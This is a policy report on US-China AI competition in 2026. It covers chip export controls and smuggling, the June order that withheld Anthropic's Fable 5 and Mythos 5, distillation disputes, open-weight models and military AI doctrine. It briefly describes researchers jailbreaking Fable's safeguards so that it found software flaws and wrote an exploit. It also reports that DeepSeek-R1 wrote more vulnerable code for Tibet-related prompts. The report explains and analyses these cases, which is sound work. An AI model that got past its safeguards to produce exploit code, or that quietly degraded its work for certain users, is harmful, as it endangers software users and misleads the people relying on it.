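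Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecasts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that sum would buy about 80,000 H200s, or roughly 4 percent of the computing power China already had. That is too little to make China dependent on American chips or to close the gap with the United States.

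#### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how smuggling chips and renting out computing power can overlap. Megaspeed sold computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which the old rules did not prohibit. American officials suspect it of also helping to move Nvidia chips into China, which would be illegal. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Megaspeed says its business was lawful, according to *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Straits Times, 2026).

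ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) reports that BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, along with a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had business ties to it. By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

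Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said the Commerce Department had acted late. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, the delay was as much a political choice as a result of the difficulty of tracking chips. BIS also announced, unusually, in its press release on the new remote-access rule (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. When controls depend on which department is winning an argument in Washington, they are hard for foreign companies to plan around and easier for smugglers to wait out.

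Megaspeed is one sign of leakage. Another is the report by Yang (2026), *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, that universities already on an American blacklist had obtained Nvidia chips. Smuggled chips may supply a third of China's computing power but only about 4 percent of the world's, so they matter a great deal to Chinese developers but barely change the overall American lead.

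#### Chinese chips

China's own factories cannot yet fill the gap. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older lithography machines, which is slower and ruins more chips. A BIS official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Much of the higher figure came from stockpiled processors that TSMC had made for a company without knowing that the company was acting for Huawei.

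BIS responded to that episode by telling foundries to presume that many advanced chips are restricted unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives foundries fewer ways to rebut that presumption when a chip's designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. This change may prove as important as the limits on renting, because TSMC can mistakenly make far more restricted processors than smugglers can carry.

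Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had about 80 percent of the processing speed of Nvidia's H100, but it was not easy to use. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to run the model. Chinese software may improve faster than Chinese factories, since it needs no foreign machines. Even then, the factories would limit how many chips Huawei could sell.

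#### What Chinese laboratories say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge partly to having less computing power for training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

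Chinese laboratories' complaints about chip shortages are more credible because they contradict Beijing's message that American controls do not work. The laboratories do have reasons to complain, since a shortage excuses a weaker model and may attract state support. But their complaints also fit the record of Chinese models, which have generally been efficient and some months behind the frontier, as one would expect from good engineers with too few chips.

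Nvidia's revenue gives a rough idea of what would have happened without controls. China and a few smaller restricted markets provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue before the October 2023 rules, whereas China has received only about 10 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022. The comparison is loose because American spending has grown sharply and Beijing has discouraged purchases, but the controls have probably still deprived China of a substantial amount of computing power.

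The controls have probably also brought Huawei more customers at home, as Nvidia and other critics warn. But China's drive for self-sufficiency predates them, since SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips before October 2022.

### China's counter-leverage

China has learned to use export controls too. Great powers now use these controls, once a specialised arms-control tool, to preserve their economic advantage over one another, according to China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch government-funded research network. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines because they lacked magnets.

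In October 2025 China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. For a $150 million lithography machine, that would be $150,000 worth of magnets and similar parts. Beijing would review applications involving the most advanced chips case by case.

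The threat worked. Under a truce that Trump and Xi reached at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States suspended a new rule that would have extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a listed one. That rule would have made smuggling through subsidiaries much harder. Washington had restricted China for three years with little harm to itself, until China threatened its supply of rare earths.

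Rare earths may give China less leverage over time. The ores are not scarce, and refining them is far easier than copying an ASML machine. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American producer, and to guarantee it a minimum price. But new refineries and magnet factories take years to reach full output, so China can probably keep using this leverage for the rest of the decade.

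### The allies whose consent matters

American controls on chipmaking depend on what companies in four other places will sell. Since 2022 Washington has worked with the Netherlands and Japan in particular to restrict chipmaking equipment, as the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* (2026) recounts. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and Japan restricted 23 types of equipment in 2023. Both countries got exemptions from some American rules in return for adopting similar controls. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list in 2025.

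Restricting chipmaking tool sales to China is expensive for the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. China bought more from the Dutch toolmaker ASML in 2024 than any other country. American toolmakers also lose sales, and the Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites research from the New York Federal Reserve that found "significant costs" for the companies the controls are supposed to protect. If only American firms stop selling, Japanese or Dutch competitors can take their customers, so American firms want allies to face the same rules. Senators have proposed forcing the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, which suggests that persuasion alone is not always enough.

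China can also retaliate against allies for their own decisions. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and Beijing responded by blocking exports from the company's factory in China. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers could not build cars without them. In November, the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

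South Korea's cooperation may matter most over the next few years. Epoch AI's low forecast for Huawei's output in 2028 holds only if Huawei cannot get foreign high-bandwidth memory, much of which is Korean. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and the foreign direct product rule lets it apply the restrictions to Korean factories because they use American equipment. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China, and in 2025 Washington replaced their standing permission to bring in American equipment with an offer of yearly approvals. Seoul would risk those factories and its supply of Nvidia processors if it broke with Washington, but Beijing could retaliate against the same factories if Seoul cooperates.

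## Whether the best models will be withheld or will spread

Withholding a model can be much quicker than stopping a shipment of chips, because most foreign users of American models never hold a copy. They send questions to the developer's servers, and the developer can cut them off within hours. In June 2026, the United States cut off everyone abroad this way, including its allies.

### The June order

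On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 lacked those classifiers and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for approved organisations that defend software against attack (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on the company's own staff. Anthropic switched both off for all users. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as apparently the first export control on specific AI models.

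| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order creating voluntary government review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to trusted partners |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
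| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The official reason was national security. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, but said it had received only "verbal evidence" of one, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to Amazon researchers who had got Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The administration says Anthropic did not take Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

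Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's prompts and access to those models could check it. If Anthropic is right, the government withheld something foreigners could already get elsewhere. Four members of Congress asked about this in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

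Politics may have played a part too. Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), and the company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February. But the government also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to hold back its next model, so a grudge is unlikely to be the only reason.

Washington lifted the controls in stages. More than 100 American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future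 models. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working out with officials which other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, could have Mythos. Foreign partners' access therefore still depended on Washington's goodwill after the legal restriction ended.

At the government's request, but without an export order, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. Bloomberg put the number at 20, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to such a process becoming "the long-term default", saying it keeps good tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. Officials cleared the full release on 7 July, in what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called case-by-case negotiation.

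The order of 2 June gives that negotiation a framework. The National Security Agency runs classified tests to identify "covered frontier models", and developers can submit models for review 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The scheme also covers the choice of trusted early users, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026). All of it is voluntary, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could come to feel obliged to follow it. Within a month, OpenAI was delaying a release while calling the delay undesirable.

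#### Is answering a question an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a given kind of transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis weak. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by customers from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners and did not name any military-intelligence use. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and public notice that the statute requires.

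The larger difficulty is whether access to a model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who chats with Fable sees its answers, not its weights or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that a user with enough answers can train a copy. The essay counters that the rules on deemed exports already exempt the compiled form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

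Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the question was settled. The November rule on remote computing avoided that question because it regulates chips, not access.

### What the allies did

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the order. Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, and that President Macron expected progress within weeks. European leaders mostly avoided the quarrel with Anthropic and lobbied to be counted as trusted partners.

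European politicians talked about moving away from American technology. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said on 16 June that the country would adopt a model based on Mistral's technology and that its domestic intelligence agency would replace the American software company Palantir with a French firm (Kim, 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected similar reactions from London to Helsinki.

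Little of this resulted from the order. The European Commission had published its technological sovereignty package, which set a target of €422 billion in investment over a decade, on 3 June, nine days before the order. Only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet the package's strong European standard. Intelligence agencies do not usually choose a new supplier in four days, so the order probably affected the timing of the French announcement more than the decision. The EU also joined Pax Silica the same month. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that foreigners would take the order as a warning not to build their future on American AI. Judging by the speeches, they did, but there is much less sign of it in what they bought.

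### Ways to withhold a model

| Method | Who decides | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Developer, sometimes at a government's request | GPT-5.6 | Lasts only weeks |
| Approved users | Developer and government | Mythos 5 | A careless or dishonest member |
| Weakened public version | Developer | Fable 5 | Jailbreaks |
| Regional block | Developer | OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans on use from China | Proxies and resellers |
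| Licence | Government | The order of 12 June | Checking who the user is |

All five control access rather than possession. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, puts this distinction at the centre of the dispute. The controls work only while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. They also leave companies to enforce nationality restrictions. Greenberg Traurig advised clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a business whose sales software automatically sends requests to Fable may have to know the nationality of every employee who uses that software.

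### How models get out anyway

The simplest way to spread a model is to publish its weights, and nobody can reverse that. Theft can also spread a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In a 2024 report, the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the servers.

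Rivals can also work out the method for themselves. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's intermediate steps so that competitors could not learn from them. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, and described how to train one.

### The distillation dispute

American companies say that Chinese ones did not work everything out for themselves. Distillation starts with a list of prompts $x$. The copier collects the stronger model's answers $y$ and adjusts the weaker model's parameters $\theta$ until it finds those answers likely, by minimising

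$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log q_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $q_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the weaker model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The copier never needs the stronger model's weights.

DeepSeek's R1 paper shows how well a model can learn from a stronger model's answers. The company fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 samples, most of them R1's worked answers, and the resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same base model reached 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error. Using R1's answers was legitimate because DeepSeek owned R1, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

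In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these claims on IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a Congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used third-party services to hide the source of their requests. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

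China's foreign ministry called the White House's accusation groundless and an attack on the progress of Chinese AI. DeepSeek gave a more specific answer to an earlier suspicion when *Nature* published its R1 paper in 2025. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it had collected contained some.

The American evidence is detailed, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic published totals and not logs. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls. If its figures are right, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of samples it used on the Qwen model, so they could have improved a few skills but would hardly explain a frontier-class model. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 16 times the number of Qwen samples. These comparisons are rough because an exchange is not the same as a training sample, but they suggest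 that "Chinese AI is distilled" fits some companies much better than others.

Thousands of fake accounts used for distillation can go unnoticed among hundreds of millions of users but would stand out among GPT-5.6's 20 preview partners, so approved-user programmes protect well against distillation on this scale. A weakened public version protects less. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a copier with access to Fable can collect almost all of the model's outputs except those the classifiers block.

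### Who uses open-weight models

Chinese open models overtook American ones in new downloads during 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers. Downloads are a crude measure, because automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a large model that serves a whole company may be downloaded only once.

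However, closed models, most of them American, still had the majority of paid use in a 2025 study by OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The study covered 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Chinese open models averaged about 13 percent of weekly traffic over a year, up from about 1 percent in late 2024, and came close to 30 percent in some weeks. In April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 briefly led one index of open-weight models, as Rohozinski notes, so Chinese developers were ahead on quality as well as popularity, at least among models anyone can download.

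There is less evidence on individual countries. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of chatbot use in 2025:

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |

Several African countries were above 10 percent, while the share in North America and Europe was very low. Microsoft sells competing products, but the pattern it reports is plausible because DeepSeek did best where American companies did not compete. Apart from China, every country in the table has faced American sanctions, and leading American AI companies did not offer their chatbots in most of them. These figures count people who use DeepSeek's service, though, and most of them send their questions to a company in China. The service is free, but it doesn't give them the independence of running the weights themselves.

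### Does a downloaded model make a country independent?

A country that loses access to foreign AI services can use an openly released model as an emergency backup, and this may cost less than one might expect. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, so at one byte each it needs around 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes. A ministry could run the model for a small number of staff on one such server, but serving a whole country's schools and hospitals would take thousands of imported chips.

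The other weakness of open models is that users depend on the developer for updates, because developers usually keep private the training data and much of the method needed to build the next generation. Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, is more open. Rohozinski describes it as a fully open 70-billion-parameter model, trained on the Swiss national supercomputer in more than 1,000 languages. Other countries can study and repeat the whole process, but they would still need the hardware, and the Swiss supercomputer itself runs on Nvidia chips. Apertus is also far weaker than the best Chinese open models, so for now a country that wants a model it could rebuild has to accept worse performance.

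#### Do models carry their makers' politics?

Chinese and American models differ, to a degree that depends heavily on the subject. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, and repeated the test 100 times. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while the GPT and Llama models refused less than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. They refused less often in English than in Chinese, but the problem remained.

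Questions chosen because Beijing censors them will make Chinese models look worst. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) instead asked models from several countries to describe about 4,000 political figures, without asking for an opinion, and then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Western and Chinese models differed over figures involved in geopolitical conflicts, but Western models also differed among themselves, and the same model gave different ratings in English and in Chinese. American models are therefore not a neutral standard for judging the others. The American government also tries to influence their politics. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models free of what he called ideological bias.

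A model's country of origin matters less for some kinds of judgement. Jensen and colleagues (2025) at CSIS gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. Alibaba's Qwen2 recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o did, but so did Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A foreign ministry that chose an American model to avoid this tendency could still have ended up with it.

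Political training can also affect work unrelated to politics. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19 percent of the time, and 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so a filter on a Chinese server could not have caused the difference. It thought the difference was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the Party line than something planned. A buyer who tested the model only on political questions would be unlikely to find such a flaw. Perplexity showed that retraining can remove refusals, but developers can only use it to fix faults they have thought to look for.

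### What would show that withholding is winning

Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that access to the best models would stay restricted only if performance depended on huge amounts of compute, American laboratories prevented others from distilling their models and kept their methods secret, and the United States kept its lead in chips. In late 2026 the American lead in compute is large, but the laboratories have not shown that they can keep their methods secret.

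The most direct sign that the best models are being withheld successfully would be a longer Chinese lag. Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, so a lag above 14 months for two or three generations in a row would break with the past. Restrictions would also have to last longer than rivals need to catch up. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview, and both delays were far too short to matter. Mythos-class hacking ability is a better candidate for a lasting restriction, because Anthropic has offered it only to approved users since April. A Chinese decision to stop publishing the weights of strong models would also limit their spread, without any American effort.

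If Chinese models fall further behind, the cause could be either withholding or a shortage of chips. Comparing skills could help distinguish the two. Withholding would be the likely cause if the models fell behind only in what American companies block, such as advanced hacking, whereas a chip shortage should slow them down in everything. Kimi K3 appears to fit the first pattern, since it is close to the frontier in general ability but well below it in hacking. But hacking was also DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest area in CAISI's May tests against GPT-5.5, a model that OpenAI was not withholding from anyone in particular. Chinese developers may instead have put less work into hacking, in which case they could close much of that gap without access to Mythos.

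## Whether rivals abroad or institutions at home shape AI doctrine

Access to chips and models limits what a country's armed forces can do with AI, but still leaves them with choices. American officials usually explain their choices by pointing to foreign rivals. But armed forces also have routines, budgets and suppliers to protect, and a government can cite a foreign threat to justify something it wanted anyway.

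### Five explanations

The American political scientist Barry Posen framed the debate in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Balance-of-power theory holds that doctrine follows threats. When danger grows, civilian leaders scrutinise their armed forces and make them change, often with help from dissenting officers. Organisation theory treats armed services as bureaucracies that want money, independence and predictable routines. They resist new ways of fighting and tend to prefer offence, because attacking lets them follow their own plan instead of reacting to an enemy's.

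British air defence is Posen's best-known example. In the 1930s the Royal Air Force mainly wanted bombers, but ministers who feared a German air attack pushed for fighters. Those fighters, guided by radar, won the Battle of Britain. Posen found both theories useful but thought the balance of power explained somewhat more, particularly when war seemed close.

A state that wants an innovation may still be unable to adopt it. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required major organisational change, so few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, but established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it because it did not fit the way they already fought.

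States also imitate one another. Waltz expected competition to make them copy whatever wins wars. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations that don't know what works copy respected ones to look competent, whether or not it helps. Companies may matter too, since armed forces increasingly buy AI designed for other customers. Bego observes that the war in Ukraine convinced many military planners that they need commercial technology companies as well as arms makers.

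| Explanation | What it predicts for military AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | Civilians force changes after a rival's advance or a battlefield shock | States facing the same rival adopt very different doctrines |
| Organisation theory | Services fit AI into existing units and neglect defence | Services give up money and people without outside pressure |
| Money and capacity | Cheap, simple AI spreads widely, while demanding systems stay with a few | Poor or rigid forces quickly adopt demanding systems |
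| Imitation | Countries with different threats adopt similar words and structures | Doctrines differ as much as the threats do |
| Company influence | Military rules follow what suppliers sell and permit | Governments override their suppliers at little cost |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Looking at who pushed for a change and what they were reacting to helps tell them apart.

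### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once activated. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the American government has called "appropriate" a "flexible term". A commander may be able to exercise that judgment before launch. A defence official went further than the text, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive.

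Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons, although the deputy secretary can waive most of that review for urgent military need. As of early 2023, no weapon appeared to have gone through the review. Breaking Defense reasoned that either none had qualified for it or officials had granted waivers.

Organisational concerns explain this rule better than any foreign weapon does. Horowitz, the scholar of military innovation, worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon. He told reporters that it was partly meant to include the department's newer policies on responsible and ethical AI, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Military services that prefer predictable routines also have reason to distrust a weapon that might behave unexpectedly.

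The definitions leave gaps. A "semi-autonomous" weapon may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If each drone then searches for tanks on its own, it is unclear whether the commander's original choice still covers the attack, or who is responsible if the drones hit something else.

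The directive also governs weapons but not software that suggests targets to people, so it largely did not apply to Claude's use in the Maven targeting system during the Iran war. Early in that war the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, and limits on a missile's autonomy would not have corrected that listing.

### The 2026 strategy

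Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set different priorities in January 2026. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, committed itself to becoming an "AI-first" force. Hegseth told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and he wanted new commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board", meeting monthly, could waive any requirement not set by statute.

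Hegseth called military AI a race, but his six-page document never names China, Russia or any other rival, though a classified annex may. He attributed the speed of the race to innovation by American companies and focused mostly on the department's own obstacles, such as slow certification and units that would not share data. Posen would expect this of a civilian trying to change a reluctant organisation, except that the threat is surprisingly vague.

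The Pentagon's latest AI-acceleration strategy was its third in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The Pentagon therefore kept pursuing speed after the presidency changed, but dropped its emphasis on ethics. Rivalry with China, which both administrations feared, explains the pursuit of speed well. But because the rival stayed the same, it can't explain why the restraints changed.

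In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump then gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. He accused competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he also complained about bureaucracy under earlier presidents and dependence on single suppliers.

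Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western reporting, said that under the US military's revised targeting doctrine, AI would start actions under human control, partly because of adversaries' progress. Russian state media have an interest in making American forces look reckless, though the summary also says that humans must initiate action under current rules.

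In Congress, the Senate Armed Services Committee moved in the opposite direction. On 10 June it finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A defence secretary could then no longer remove the standard by rewriting a directive. NOTUS reported that the bill would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear strike, but would not define the human judgment it requires.

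### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop limits on weapons use that were stricter than the government's own. The company barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare", whereas Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Hegseth's January strategy had made a clash likely by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, or by about 8 July.

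Anthropic got much less time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the court opinion, gives the dates. Hegseth met the company's chief executive on 24 February and demanded agreement by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th, and the war with Iran began two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered its removal as soon as practical and within 180 days.

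Both sides had a serious argument about safety. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said a model with too many restrictions might stop working in the middle of an operation. Judges have divided over the dispute:

- In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two designations as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.
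- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found the Pentagon's fears reasonable, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

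The dispute only partly supports the idea that companies shape doctrine. Anthropic could not keep its limits in place at the Pentagon, and OpenAI was ready to supply the department instead. But the conflict seems to have changed national policy within about three months. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely see this as a response to Anthropic.

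Companies have more influence over the armed forces' capabilities than over the rules for what they are allowed to do. A department that wants each new model within 30 days will organise its work around products designed mainly for offices and programmers. Recruits from the private sector also run the Pentagon's AI office. They include its head, Cameron Stanley, whom Hegseth praised in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

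### How cheap drones changed American policy

It took much longer for a lesson from the battlefield to reach American budgets and rules. The main steps were:

| Date | What happened | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Russia and Ukraine use cheap drones in great numbers | Battlefield lesson |
| August 2023 | The Pentagon starts Replicator, to field thousands of drones within two years | Programme |
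| June 2025 | Ukraine strikes distant Russian airfields with small drones | Battlefield lesson |
| July 2025 | Congress provides $1.4 billion to expand the small-drone industry | Budget |
| July 2025 | Hegseth lets lower-level commanders buy small drones and treat them as consumables | Rule |
| February–March 2026 | The United States and Iran use attack drones against each other | Battlefield lesson |
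| June 2026 | Trump orders the update of Directive 3000.09 | Rule |
| September 2026 | Hegseth announces Autonomous Warfare Command | Organisation |

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025, showed why autonomy mattered. Operators chose the targets, but the drones could continue after losing radio contact and use computer vision to find their aim points, so jamming no longer guaranteed that an attack would fail.

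Cost was the other lesson. If a defender fires $n$ interceptors at $c_I$ dollars each to stop a drone that costs $c_D$, it spends

$$E=\frac{n\,c_I}{c_D}$$

times as much as the attacker. One Patriot missile costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone very roughly $35,000, so $E$ is about 114. A rich country can win every such engagement and still run out of missiles. The United States responded partly by imitation. In December 2025 it sent the Middle East an American drone modelled on the Shahed, which its forces then used against Iran.

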